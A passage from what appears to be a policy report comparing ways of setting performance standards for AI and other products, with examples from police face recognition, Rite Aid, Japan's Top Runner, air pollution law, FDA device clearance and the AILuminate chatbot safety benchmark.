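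*Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, reports that the inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026 and that 74 percent returned at least one possible match. That is about 15 percent more searches than POST gives for 2024. The share returning a possible match was 56 percent before the brief change of threshold. The increase fits a permissive setting, though forces may also be searching with different pictures.

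Their findings also weaken the main defence of that setting. In some cases officers relied too heavily on a possible match and did too few further checks, and forces did not always record their searches. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database. POST links retrospective face recognition to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

The laboratory has also tested Apollo 4, an algorithm designed for live cameras by the Israeli company Corsight. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports that the laboratory looked at fairness at three thresholds (50, 55 and 63) and with watchlists of 1,800 and 18,000 pictures. The differences between groups were not statistically significant at 55 and 63. The summary does not include this finding for 50.

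Apollo 4 may well be fairer than Cognitec 5.5, but this result can't show it. The Cognitec test used 180,000 pictures, ten times as many as the longer watchlist. If false positives fall in proportion to the number of pictures, Cognitec at 0.80 would have a false positive rate of about 0.27 percent overall and about 1 percent for Black women on 18,000 pictures. Those figures are close to its rates at 0.85 on the full collection, which the laboratory found too low to assess. At 0.80, the setting that caused the scandal, the old software might therefore have received the same verdict as Apollo 4 on the same watchlist.

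Live systems can look so good partly because their watchlists are short. POST reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the London police's live cameras in 2024–25 were correct. But Essex Police paused its live deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), which does not name the supplier.

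### Rite Aid, where nobody measured

A laboratory examined the Police National Database, but systems run by private owners often get no such check. The clearest case is Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case against the company in December 2023.

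According to the FTC's complaint, Rite Aid did not ask either of its two vendors whether anyone had tested the software for accuracy, and one vendor's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. The company filled its watchlist with tens of thousands of entries, many of them poor-quality images from security cameras and employees' phones, and did not track false positives. Staff followed customers, searched them or told them to leave because of false matches, and one of those searched was an 11-year-old girl. Over five days the software raised more than 900 alerts for a single watchlist entry, in more than 130 shops from New York to Seattle. The FTC also found that false positives were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones.

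Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said the programme was a pilot in a limited number of shops. It settled, and the order barred it from using face recognition for surveillance for five years.

The FTC argued that Rite Aid's use of its software without reasonable safeguards was an unfair practice. It did not have to show that the software was worse than rival products, which would have been hard because nobody had measured its error rate in the shops. A rule based on the best or the median product can do little in such a case until somebody has tested the one being used.

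### Why old and badly set systems stay in use

Licences are one cause. A buyer usually licenses a particular version and keeps it when a better one appears, unless the contract requires an update or a member of staff arranges one. Police in the Australian state of New South Wales licensed a Cognitec algorithm in 2011, never updated it and stopped using it only in 2025. Biometric Update suggests that vendors or regulators should insist on time limits in contracts, an issue that also concerns buyers other than police.

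Upgrading also takes work. The software stores each face as a template, a string of numbers that another algorithm generally cannot read, so changing the algorithm means processing every photograph again. For the Police National Database, that would involve reprocessing 19 million pictures, then running new tests, setting a new threshold and retraining operators.

The top-ranked algorithm may also not be the one in the product. Cognitec develops three series of algorithms that differ in speed, memory use and template size. Its 2024 entry in NIST's tests belongs to the C series and, according to Cognitec, falls between the versions in 5.5 and 5.9. The police product uses the B series, so the NIST score does not measure the algorithm a police buyer would get.

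Poor settings have a different cause. The people who choose a threshold notice the leads they lose, while the people the software wrongly lists have no part in the decision and may never hear of it. This helps explain why the 2024 change lasted about a month. The Home Office now intends to create an independent body with powers to enforce standards, according to its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). If those standards cover thresholds, the forces will no longer make the final decision on them.

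Price surely matters too, but it is the hardest of these causes to document. The New South Wales police gave no official reason for dropping Cognitec, and observers speculated about both cost and differences in performance between demographic groups. The force replaced it with open-source software that it adapted itself, so it has no vendor to supply new versions and must do any testing and updating on its own.

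## What happens when the best system sets the standard?

Some of the false matches that British police received in 2025 were probably avoidable, because the maker of their software had already released later versions. Avoidable errors like these are the main argument for tying rules to the best system. If a product is on sale, its error rate is achievable, so a company whose product does much worse can't blame the limits of the technology. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation has urged governments to use only the most accurate face recognition algorithms.

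Japan's rules for appliances and American rules for toxic air pollution set standards directly from the best performers, and both have been in force long enough to show results. American discrimination law and EU product law contain weaker versions of this approach.

### Japan's Top Runner programme

Japan has had energy efficiency standards since 1980, but officials seldom revised them and settled most of them in negotiations with industry. In 1998 the government designed a replacement called Top Runner, which covers products such as cars, refrigerators and air conditioners. It works in a cycle:

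1. Officials survey the products on sale in a category and find the most efficient one.
2. They derive a target from that product. According to APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies, they also count the progress they expect, so the target can be higher than anything on sale.
3. They set a target year, three to ten years away.
4. In that year, each manufacturer or importer must reach the target on average across everything it sold in the category.
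5. Officials look for the new top runner and start again.

The target applies to an average weighted by sales, so a company can keep selling an inefficient refrigerator if it sells enough efficient ones. The IEA's *Top Runner Programme* describes this as deliberate, since companies may have commercial reasons to offer both. Averaging makes sense for energy because electricity saved in one kitchen offsets electricity wasted in another. It suits face recognition less well, because avoiding a false match in one shop doesn't help a person whom staff wrongly stop in another.

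If a company misses its target, the minister can publicise the failure and order it to improve. A company that ignores the order risks a fine of less than 1 million yen or a year in prison. *Energy Efficiency Standards for Japanese Appliances* calls these penalties "quite weak" and puts more weight on the damage to a company's reputation.

Japan's Agency for Natural Resources and Energy reports that efficiency improved more than expected, by 48.8 percent for petrol cars between 1995 and 2010, 43.0 percent for refrigerators between 2005 and 2010, and 32.3 percent for some types of air conditioner between 1997 and 2007. The car figure probably measures distance per litre, in which case fuel use per kilometre fell by about a third.

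These figures compare products before and after, so they include whatever progress companies would have made anyway. APEC's *Household Appliances in Japan and the Philippines* credits Japan's appliance policies, which also include labels and subsidies, with significant energy savings but finds no clear evidence that they were cost-effective.

### Toxic air pollution

The US Clean Air Act shows why a legislature might prefer to base limits on the best performers instead of deciding how much harm is acceptable. From 1970 the Act required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit each toxic pollutant to a level that protected health with an ample margin of safety, but scientists often didn't know what that level was. By 1990 EPA had listed only eight pollutants and set limits for seven, according to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., in *United States Sugar Corporation v.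 Environmental Protection Agency* (2016).

Congress then listed 189 pollutants itself and told EPA to start from what the cleanest plants already achieved. For large polluters the procedure is:

- **Categories.** EPA groups similar plants together and separates new plants from existing ones.
- **New plants.** They must be at least as clean as the best-controlled similar plant.
- **Existing plants.** They must match the average of the best-performing 12 percent, or of the best five if the category has fewer than 30 plants. EPA may not consider cost when it sets this minimum or the one for new plants.
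- **Going further.** EPA then asks whether plants could do better still, and here it must weigh cost.
- **Reviews.** Within eight years EPA checks whether the remaining risk to health is acceptable. Every eight years it also checks whether better technology justifies tighter limits.

Smaller polluters can get looser limits, based on generally available technology.

An AI regulator could copy the split between new and existing plants by holding new contracts to the best system and installed systems to the average of the top group. But this split gives owners a reason to keep what they have. The Act partly addresses this problem by treating an existing plant as new if its owner changes it in a way that raises emissions appreciably.

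EPA has issued standards for more than 230 categories of polluter, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026). EPA's *Reducing Emissions of Hazardous Air Pollutants* projects that the standards for large polluters will cut emissions by about 1.7 million tons a year when fully in force. A 2014 EPA report to Congress estimated that industrial sites had cut emissions by 1.5 million tons a year since 1990, according to EHS Daily Advisor's *Major Findings from the Second Integrated Urban Air Report to Congress*. Waste360's *MACT Regulations Help Clean Up WTE* reports that plants that burn waste for energy cut their mercury emissions by 95 percent, more than the 92 percent forecast.

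This is a much better record than that of the 20 years before 1990. But Congress also drew up the list of pollutants at the same time, so the faster pace can't all be due to basing limits on the best performers. The Act adds a risk review because tons of pollution don't measure harm to health, and even the cleanest plants in an industry may be dangerous to live near.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

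American discrimination law compares one practice with another, case by case. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, allows claims of disparate impact, where a practice harms one group more than another even if nobody intended it. The worker first shows that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

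Suppose an employer screens applicants with software that passes 40 percent of men and 24 percent of women. A rival product predicts job performance just as well but passes 36 percent of men and 33 percent of women, which makes it a less discriminatory alternative. The fairest product sets the standard, but only among products that work equally well.

Lenders had a similar duty under federal rules until 2026. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), they could not use a practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group unless it met a legitimate business need that a less discriminatory alternative couldn't reasonably meet.

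In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate impact. Several have since changed their rules:

- **Lending.** The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its lending rules, as Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reported in April.
- **Federal funding.** The Labor Department did the same in July 2026 for organisations that receive its grants, according to HR Dive (2026), and KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a similar rule from the health department.
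- **Housing.** The housing department has proposed repealing its rule, although Spencer Fane's *HUD Moves to Dismantle Its Disparate Impact Framework* notes that claims recognised by the courts would survive.
- **Employment.** The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a plan to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on hiring tests, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

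The Justice Department has also narrowed its reading of the third step. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that the worker must prove the alternative is equally effective, counting cost, and must lose if that is reasonably debatable. It reasons that an employer who turns down a free improvement invites suspicion of deliberate discrimination, while one who turns down an expensive improvement has an innocent explanation. It also argues that a looser rule pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. On this reading, an employer could refuse the fairer screening software because it cost more. The opposing view goes back to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which held that good intentions don't excuse hiring procedures that work as barriers unrelated to the job.

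National Law Review's *The Death of Disparate Impact* (2026) points out that the opinion is neither a court ruling nor a change in the law. Title VII still contains the duty, and private plaintiffs and state governments can still sue employers. In September 2026 fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, according to the fair housing group NFHA (2026). The retreat matters more for federal funding, because the Supreme Court has held that individuals can't bring disparate impact claims under the part of the Act that covers it. In October the Court agreed to hear a school admissions case that could also affect employment claims, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*.

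Institutions sometimes switch to a fairer product when the law doesn't require it. On the day the lending rule came out, federal housing agencies announced that mortgage lenders could use newer credit scores, which can assess more borrowers and consider rent payments. *Efforts to curb disparate impact continue despite regulatory easing*, an opinion article in National Mortgage News, calls this "a less discriminatory alternative in all but name".

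### "State of the art" in EU law

The EU's AI Act ties its requirements least closely to the best system. *Article 8*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to meet the Act's requirements "taking into account" the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The words "generally acknowledged" suggest accepted good practice rather than the best performance. The Commission's non-binding summary refers instead to "the latest developments in AI technology", which sounds stricter.

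The Medical Device Regulation uses the same phrase as Article 8, and under EU guidance from 2020, "state of the art" does not necessarily mean the most technologically advanced solution. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also uses the term.

This wording lets the standard rise with practice, without new legislation or an up-to-date ranking of systems. But it allows wide variation in performance. The eye-screening products in the London study all had European certification or were waiting for it, though their false positive rates were very different. The AI Act's version is untested because an amending regulation that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk obligations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

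### No system is best at everything

When the EPA set limits for industrial boilers and waste incinerators, it often found that a plant among the cleanest for one pollutant was among the dirtiest for another. It therefore based each pollutant's limit on the plants that performed best for that pollutant. Among 28 small, remote incinerators, only two met all the resulting limits for existing units, and none met all the limits for new ones.

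Industry groups sued, arguing that the law required EPA to copy real plants instead of a "hypothetical composite". The D.C. Circuit sided with EPA. To pick a single best plant, EPA would have had to add up tons of different pollutants or rank how dangerous they were, and Congress had given no guidance on the ranking. EPA had also found no technical reason why a plant couldn't combine the controls. But the judges were deferring to the agency's reading of an ambiguous law, and the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024.

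A composite standard is riskier for detection software, because one threshold controls both missed disease and false alarms. In London, NEC found the most disease and MONA raised the fewest false alarms, but no product came close to doing both. A rule that combined their best results might require a product nobody can build.

Holding one error rate constant, as the tuberculosis study did, can rank systems when there are only two types of error to balance. It can't identify the safest language model, because different models do best on different risks. Rankings can also change between populations. OphtAI was more sensitive than two rivals in London but not in Tanzania, so the best score shows what is feasible only for patients like those in the test.

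### A top score is partly luck

Every test result is the product's true performance plus some error, and whoever picks the highest result tends to pick a lucky one. If *n* equally good products take a test with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation *s*, then:

expected top score = true score + c × s

The factor c depends only on the number of products and is about 1.42 for eight products and 1.87 for 20. If each product truly finds 90 percent of cases and the test includes 500 cases, then s = √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 500), or 1.34 percentage points.

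| Equal products tested | c | Expected top score | Chance that any of them matches it in a second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 90.8% | 33% |
| 8 | 1.42 | 91.9% | 11% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 92.5% | 5% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 93.4% | 1% |

The last column follows from symmetry. With eight equal products, a new result is as likely as any of the eight old ones to be the highest of the nine, so its chance is one in nine. This applies even to the winner, so it would usually fail a rule based on its own score.

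How much luck inflates the top score depends on the size of the test. The London study had 24,479 cases of referable disease, so luck would add only about 0.3 points to the top score among eight equal products. The actual gap between the best and worst products was about 15 points. But on a safety benchmark with 50 tasks, the best of 12 equally safe models with a true failure rate of 40 percent would look about 11 points safer than it is. Luck adds less when all the products are tested on the same cases, because a hard set of cases lowers every score.

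Differences in test inputs can also favour one system over another. Industry groups told the D.C. Circuit that the best small incinerators had been burning cleaner waste when tested. The court rejected the claim for lack of evidence, but testing them all on the same inputs would have prevented the dispute.

### Few suppliers, and some that buyers can't use

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share. It reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. The table applies the index to the five invented products A to E, again assuming that users of an excluded product move to the remaining products in proportion to their shares.

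| Rule | Suppliers left | Volume each must handle, compared with now | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1.0 times | 2,550 |
| Cap at 10% | 4 | 1.2 times | 3,220 |
| Median or better | 3 | 2.2 times | 3,580 |
| At most twice the best | 2 | 4 times | 5,200 |
| Match the best | 1 | 10 times | 10,000 |

If only one supplier remained, it could charge what it liked, and every hospital would be exposed to the same mistakes. The lung cancer products tended to flag different patients, so one may catch a cancer that another misses. A second scan at another hospital would give much less protection if both hospitals used the same product.

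Defenders of best-system rules can reply that the table assumes customers must switch at once. Top Runner requires manufacturers to improve their own products by a certain year, so a company that is behind has a chance to catch up. Whether it can depends on why it is behind. Any manufacturer can buy better insulation for its refrigerators, but an AI company usually can't buy a rival's training data.

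Security rules can further limit which systems a buyer may use. A 2018 US law bars federal agencies from buying surveillance cameras from the Chinese companies Hikvision and Dahua. If a barred company had the top score, a regulator could still treat that score as proof of what is feasible, but agencies might then have to meet a level of accuracy that none of their permitted suppliers offers. Comparing only products that the buyer may lawfully use avoids this problem, but lowers the standard wherever the excluded company is far ahead.

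### A target that keeps moving

Errors in NIST's face recognition tests have halved roughly every two years. At that rate, a product that leads the field today and never changes would comply with a limit of twice the best system's error for about two years, and with a limit of four times the best system's error for about four years.

An owner may need much of that time just to change systems, as the work of upgrading the Police National Database shows. Hospitals would have to check each new version on their own patients, and a rushed check could lead them to adopt a product that works less well for those patients despite a higher benchmark score. But some of this work is unavoidable under any rule, because vendors change their products anyway. The police case also shows what can happen when nobody forces an update.

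A moving target also affects companies' incentives. APEC says Top Runner encourages companies to develop superior products, and a company that sets the target gains a head start on its rivals. But it also raises the standard that its own cheaper models must meet. If a test is voluntary, AI developers can avoid this by not taking part.

### Averages, margins and deadlines

Averaging the top group reduces the effect of luck. With eight equal products, the average of the best five scores is expected to be 0.55 *s* above the true value, compared with 1.42 *s* for the top score alone. The group must be large enough, since 12 percent of eight products is a single product, which is presumably why Congress specified five plants for small categories. When products really differ, though, the average can set a lax standard. The five lowest false positive rates in London average 14.1 percent, more than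 three times MONA's rate.

**A statistical margin** allows for uncertainty in the result. EPA adds one, called the upper prediction limit, because emissions vary and most plants are tested in only three short runs. In the example with 500 cases, a regulator could subtract 1.645 standard errors from the top score, the usual one-sided 95 percent bound. Among eight equal products, this lowers the requirement from 91.9 to 89.7 percent, close to the true 90. Among 20 it gives 90.3 percent, still slightly too high, so the margin should grow with the number of entrants. It should also cover chance variation in the next test, because even with eight products, an equally good new product would pass only a little more than half the time. Small tests produce large margins, so a regulator using this method needs to set a minimum test size.

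**A target date** gives suppliers time to catch up and owners time to validate. It doesn't correct for luck, and people still suffer avoidable errors until then. In a fast-moving field, it also lets the standard fall behind the best system. If errors halve every two years, a target that matches today's best system and takes effect in four years will allow four times the error rate of the best system at that time. Top Runner's officials compensate by adding expected progress, but the standard then depends partly on their forecast.

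## What happens when an existing or typical product sets the standard?

A rule can also require only that a new product be about as good as one already in use. This avoids having to identify the best system or allow for the luck in its score. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared most medical AI on this basis, and AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots, grades models in a similar way. In both cases, the result depends heavily on which product is used for comparison.

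### Substantial equivalence

A company that wants to sell a moderate-risk medical device in the United States usually files a 510(k) notification. In it, the company argues that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device of its choice that is already lawfully on the market. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* lists three points of comparison: intended use, technological characteristics and performance testing. The technology may differ if it raises no different questions of safety and the data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The company does not have to compare its device with anything else on sale.

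FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them this way. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 668 of the 691 devices listed between 1995 and 2023, or 96.7 percent, took this route. If there is no suitable predicate, the company can ask for a De Novo classification, in which FDA reviews the device on its own merits and creates a new device type. The device can then serve as a predicate for others of its type, as PolicyRisk's *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools* explains.

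A chain of AI devices often starts with a De Novo decision. ContaCT, software from Viz.AI that looks for signs of stroke on CT scans, got one in February 2018, according to *The state of artificial intelligence-based FDA-approved medical devices and algorithms*. Later that year FDA cleared Aidoc's BriefCase with ContaCT as its predicate. ContaCT looks for a blocked artery in the brain, whereas that version of BriefCase looked for bleeding inside the skull. In 2019 Aidoc used it as the predicate for a version that looks for blood clots in the lungs. All three products move urgent scans up the radiologist's list. But a sensitivity that is adequate for strokes may be poor for lung clots, so after two steps the first device's results are no longer much use for judging how good the third should be.

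Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, traced the predicates of the AI devices that FDA authorised in 2024. Of these 168 devices, 159 went through 510(k). More than a third of the predicates were not AI devices, about the same share as in 2019 to 2021. A law review article, *FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (2026), examines why FDA considers such products substantially equivalent to their predicates.

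### Why regulators use it

The method is fast. In 2024 the median 510(k) review of an AI device took 151 days, and the median De Novo review took 372. Some of that difference must come from the devices, since the De Novo ones were new types of device. FDA also clears about 750 devices of all kinds through 510(k) every quarter, and assessing each from first principles would take far more staff.

Using an existing product as the standard is also cheap for companies, which can often rely on existing scans instead of running a clinical trial. Only six of the 691 devices in *Benefit-Risk Reporting* had evidence from a randomised trial. A newcomer needs no track record because it can use a rival's product as its predicate. In 2024, companies from 24 countries obtained authorisations.

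Citeline's *A No-Predicate 510(k) Future?* points out that comparison also suits the way companies develop devices, through continual updates. When a company improves its own product, the previous version is the obvious comparison. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* found eight AI detection and triage products whose companies had gone back to FDA with improved versions, so a chain of comparisons can raise the standard as well as lower it.

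### How small steps add up

Suppose FDA let each new product be up to 2 percentage points less sensitive than its predicate. (The margin is invented, and FDA does not apply one figure to all AI devices.) Then:

lowest permitted sensitivity = first product's sensitivity − number of generations × margin

If the first product finds 95 percent of cases and the rule lets each new product find 2 percentage points fewer than the last, the fifth generation after it may find 95 − 5 × 2 = 85 percent. Missed cases would then have tripled from 50 to 150 per 1,000, even though every approval followed the rule. The table compares this with two possible safeguards.

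| Generation | Compared with its predecessor | Always compared with the first product | Margin halves each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First product | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| 2 | 91% | 93% | 92% |
| 3 | 89% | 93% | 91.5% |
| 4 | 87% | 93% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 85% | 93% | 91.1% |

In 2024 the median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years. At that pace, five generations take about eleven years, and a chain that began in 2018 would now be three or four generations long.

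Small tests can let through larger drops in performance than the rule is meant to allow. Fewer than half of the devices in *Benefit-Risk Reporting* came with a stated sample size, and the median among those was 300. Suppose a company tests each product on 300 patients who have the disease, and FDA accepts the new one if its measured sensitivity is no more than 2 points below the predicate's. If the predicate truly finds 95 percent of cases, a new product that finds only 91 percent would pass about one time in six. FDA could instead require the whole 95 percent confidence interval for the gap to lie within the margin. Then even an equally good product would pass only about one time in five, and the company would need to test each product on roughly 1,900 patients with the disease for it to pass four times in five. Testing both products on the same patients would reduce the number needed, but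 for many products that would require access to a competitor's predicate.

The company also chooses its own predicate, so one with a mediocre product has a reason to look for the weakest comparable device still lawfully on sale. The standard can then end up close to the weakest deployed system without anyone intending it.

It is hard to say how much drift has happened. Only 29 percent of the AI devices authorised in 2024 had both sensitivity and specificity in their public summaries, so outsiders can't follow performance down most chains. Buyers who care about accuracy push against drift, and so do FDA's reviewers. *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, by Carey, reports that over several years FDA put every filing under one product code for computer-aided detection on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance testing. Many of those companies already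 had a similar authorisation. This is evidence that FDA scrutinises new filings, but it doesn't show what level of performance satisfied the reviewers.

### Ways to stop the drift

**A fixed comparator** would keep sensitivity at 93 percent or higher, however long the chain becomes, by requiring every product to come within 2 points of the first one. In practice, someone has to keep the original software running so that companies can test against it on the same patients, and the original is no use for a chain like ContaCT's, where later products target a different disease. The standard also doesn't rise as technology improves. Comparing each product with its best predecessor would fix that. If the third generation reached 97 percent, all later ones would need at least 95. But the best measured score is partly luck, which is a problem for any rule based on a top performer.

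If the margin halves with each new product, the total loss never reaches 4 points. But halving a margin roughly quadruples the number of patients needed to test it, so the fifth product would need about 256 times as many as the first. This approach is feasible only for very short chains.

In 2018 FDA considered steering companies towards newer predicates, the earlier devices with which they compare new products. Experts objected that any age cut-off would be arbitrary, according to Citeline's *An FDA Age-Based Predicate Policy Would Be Arbitrary, Reg Experts Complain*. An age limit would change little for AI, because three quarters of the predicates cited in 2024 had been on the market for about four years or less. It could also do harm by preventing a company from comparing its product with an older, better one.

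In 2018, FDA also proposed letting some companies show that a device meets set performance criteria instead of comparing it directly with an existing device, as Citeline's *Proposed FDA Guidance Would Provide Alternate Route For 510(k) Applications* reported. The head of FDA's device centre at the time expected this to become the "pathway of choice" for many, but only two of the 159 AI devices cleared through 510(k) in 2024 used the abbreviated route that the proposal was meant to expand.

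### What FDA changed in 2025 and 2026

A recent proposal would have removed the comparison with an existing product for some radiology AI. In December 2025, FDA invited comments on a petition from the company Harrison.ai to exempt four types of radiology AI software from 510(k) review, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Mulls Skipping Approvals for Radiology AI Aids* (2025). These included tools that detect suspected cancers and tools that sort scans by urgency. The petition would also have let manufacturers decide which checks after launch were proportionate to the risk.

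FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. According to Carey, the main reason was that one clearance doesn't show that a company can develop its next product properly. FDA also rejected the argument that radiologists would notice when the software got worse. In breast screening, for example, a doctor often can't tell a true finding from a false alarm without a biopsy. Most of the more than 45 comments on the petition opposed it.

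FDA suggested that manufacturers use predetermined change control plans instead. In such a plan, a company describes future updates and how it will test them, and FDA approves them in advance, so the company doesn't need a new filing for each update. The amount of protection against drift depends on the plan, which could hold every update to the originally cleared performance or allow a small loss each time. In 2024, only 17 percent of AI devices came with such a plan.

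Two other changes concern which device a chain of predicates starts from. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* includes guidance on best practices for selecting a predicate. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that in August 2026 FDA asked for views on a "competency-based" approach to devices that use generative AI. The Congressional Research Service had found no sign that FDA had authorised any such device, so the first one may have no obvious predicate.

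### How AILuminate grades chatbots

AILuminate comes from MLCommons, a non-profit association whose members include AI companies and universities. The benchmark tests how a chatbot responds to prompts that invite a harmful answer. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe 12 categories of hazard:

- **Physical:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm.
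- **Non-physical:** non-violent crimes, defamation, hate, privacy, intellectual property.
- **Contextual:** sexual content, and specialised advice on subjects such as health or law that lacks a disclaimer.

The official test uses 12,000 hidden prompts in each language, 1,000 for each hazard. A group of other AI models judges whether each answer violates the written standard. The score, called the violation rate, is the percentage of answers that do.

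MLCommons then divides this by the violation rate of a reference system. It builds the reference from "accessible" models, which in version 1.0 means open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. It takes the two that do best and uses the worse of their two scores, overall and for each hazard. So the standard is roughly a good small model that anyone can download, rather than the best system or the median one.

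| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Violation rate of 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | At most half the reference's rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times |
| Poor | 3 times or more |

MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* calls Good "the minimum acceptable level of safety" given the state of the art, but also calls it "competitive", which is a rather different claim. A buyer who reads Good as a pass mark might be surprised by what it allows. According to MLCommons' *English (US) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*, a system can give violating answers to as many as 36.6 percent of the weapons prompts and still be in the Good range for that hazard. The limit for hate is 16.7 percent. It is stricter because the reference models did better on hate, not because anyone judged hate to be the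 worse danger.

### The published grades

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives English grades for 15 named systems:

| Grade | Systems |
|---|---|
| Excellent | None |
| Very Good | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 9b, Phi 3.5 MoE |
| Good | Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 8b, Phi 3.5 Mini, and Mistral Large and Ministral 8B with output moderation |
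| Fair | Mistral Large and Ministral 8B without it |
| Poor | OLMo 7b |

Google's small Gemma 2 9b got a better grade than its much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, so size alone doesn't determine the grade. Filtering the output raised both Mistral models by one grade. MLCommons also published French results, but for only three systems. The moderated Mistral Large was graded Very Good in French and Good in English, while Gemma 2 9b was graded Good in French and Very Good in English. The models may behave differently in French, or the French reference may be weaker or stronger than the English one.

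These named grades are for models from 2024, which their makers have long since replaced. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) has the newest figures, from a study of jailbreaks that used version 1.4 of the standard as its baseline. Before any jailbreak, eight open-weight models gave violating answers 11.08 percent of the time on average. This figure can't show whether models have improved or worsened since version 1.0, because the study used only 264 specially selected prompts. The limit for an accessible model has also risen to 31 billion parameters, so a reference would now come from a different pool of models.

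The judges often flag harmless answers, because MLCommons tuned them to miss as few violations as possible. Ghosh and colleagues argue that these errors largely cancel out because the reference is subject to them too, but they don't cancel completely. Suppose the judges wrongly flag 10 percent of harmless answers and the reference's true violation rate is 10 percent, so that it scores 19 percent. A system with a true rate of 2 percent deserves Very Good, with a ratio of 0.2, but it scores 11.8 percent, a ratio of 0.62, and gets Good. A system with a true rate of 30 percent deserves Poor, but it scores 37 percent, a ratio of 1.9, and gets Fair. False alarms therefore push systems at both ends towards the middle of the scale, and they prevent even the safest system from getting Excellent.

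### When the reference changes

Take a chatbot that always gives violating answers to 12 percent of the prompts. Its grade depends on the reference:

| Reference's violation rate | Ratio | Chatbot's grade |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.40 | Very Good |
| 15.4% | 0.78 | Good |
| 7% | 1.71 | Fair |
| 4% | 3.00 | Poor |

The grade limits in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* imply the overall reference level of 15.4 percent in the second row. If the best small models halve their violation rate, this chatbot drops from Good to Fair without any change in its behaviour. Ghosh and colleagues expect this to happen over time and see it as a way of raising expectations, much as Top Runner does for refrigerators. This puts steady pressure on developers, but MLCommons ties each score to one version of the benchmark, so a Good from 2024 may describe a less safe product than a Good from 2026. A buyer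 comparing the two needs their violation rates on the same prompts, and a contract that requires Good has to specify the benchmark version.

Grading products by comparison has a practical advantage over setting an ambitious fixed target, because some products can always meet a comparative standard. AILuminate defines its grades so that at least two accessible systems get Good or better. A regulator could therefore require that grade without removing every product from the market.

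Grading against a reference system can also make a poor field look good. In the draft Chinese version of the benchmark, MLCommons rated 13 of 15 anonymised systems Good or better, but the grades were lenient. The limits in its *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble* imply that the reference gave violating answers to about 60 percent of the weapons prompts, compared with 24 percent in English, so a system could give violating answers to 89.5 percent of those prompts and still be rated Good for that hazard. The threshold for Poor is three times the reference's rate, which is more than 100 percent in nine of the 12 categories, so even a system that gave a violating answer to every prompt could not be rated Poor in those categories.

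This was an unfinished draft with judges that flag too much, and MLCommons warns that a good grade means lower risk than the reference, not an absence of risk. A finished version may well use better judges and a stronger reference. Still, no one could have seen the problem from the ratio alone. The 0.1 percent limit for Excellent is the only part of the scale that stays fixed as other systems change. None of the 15 English systems met it, nor did any of the 39 in the first jailbreak study.

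## What can a fixed minimum do?

A fixed minimum stays the same when companies compare their systems with weak predecessors, and a weak reference model can't make it look stricter than it is. But somebody has to choose the number and define exactly what it measures. Virginia's law on police face recognition, in force from 2022 to 2026, set a clear number but only loosely defined what it measured.

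### From a clause to an approved list

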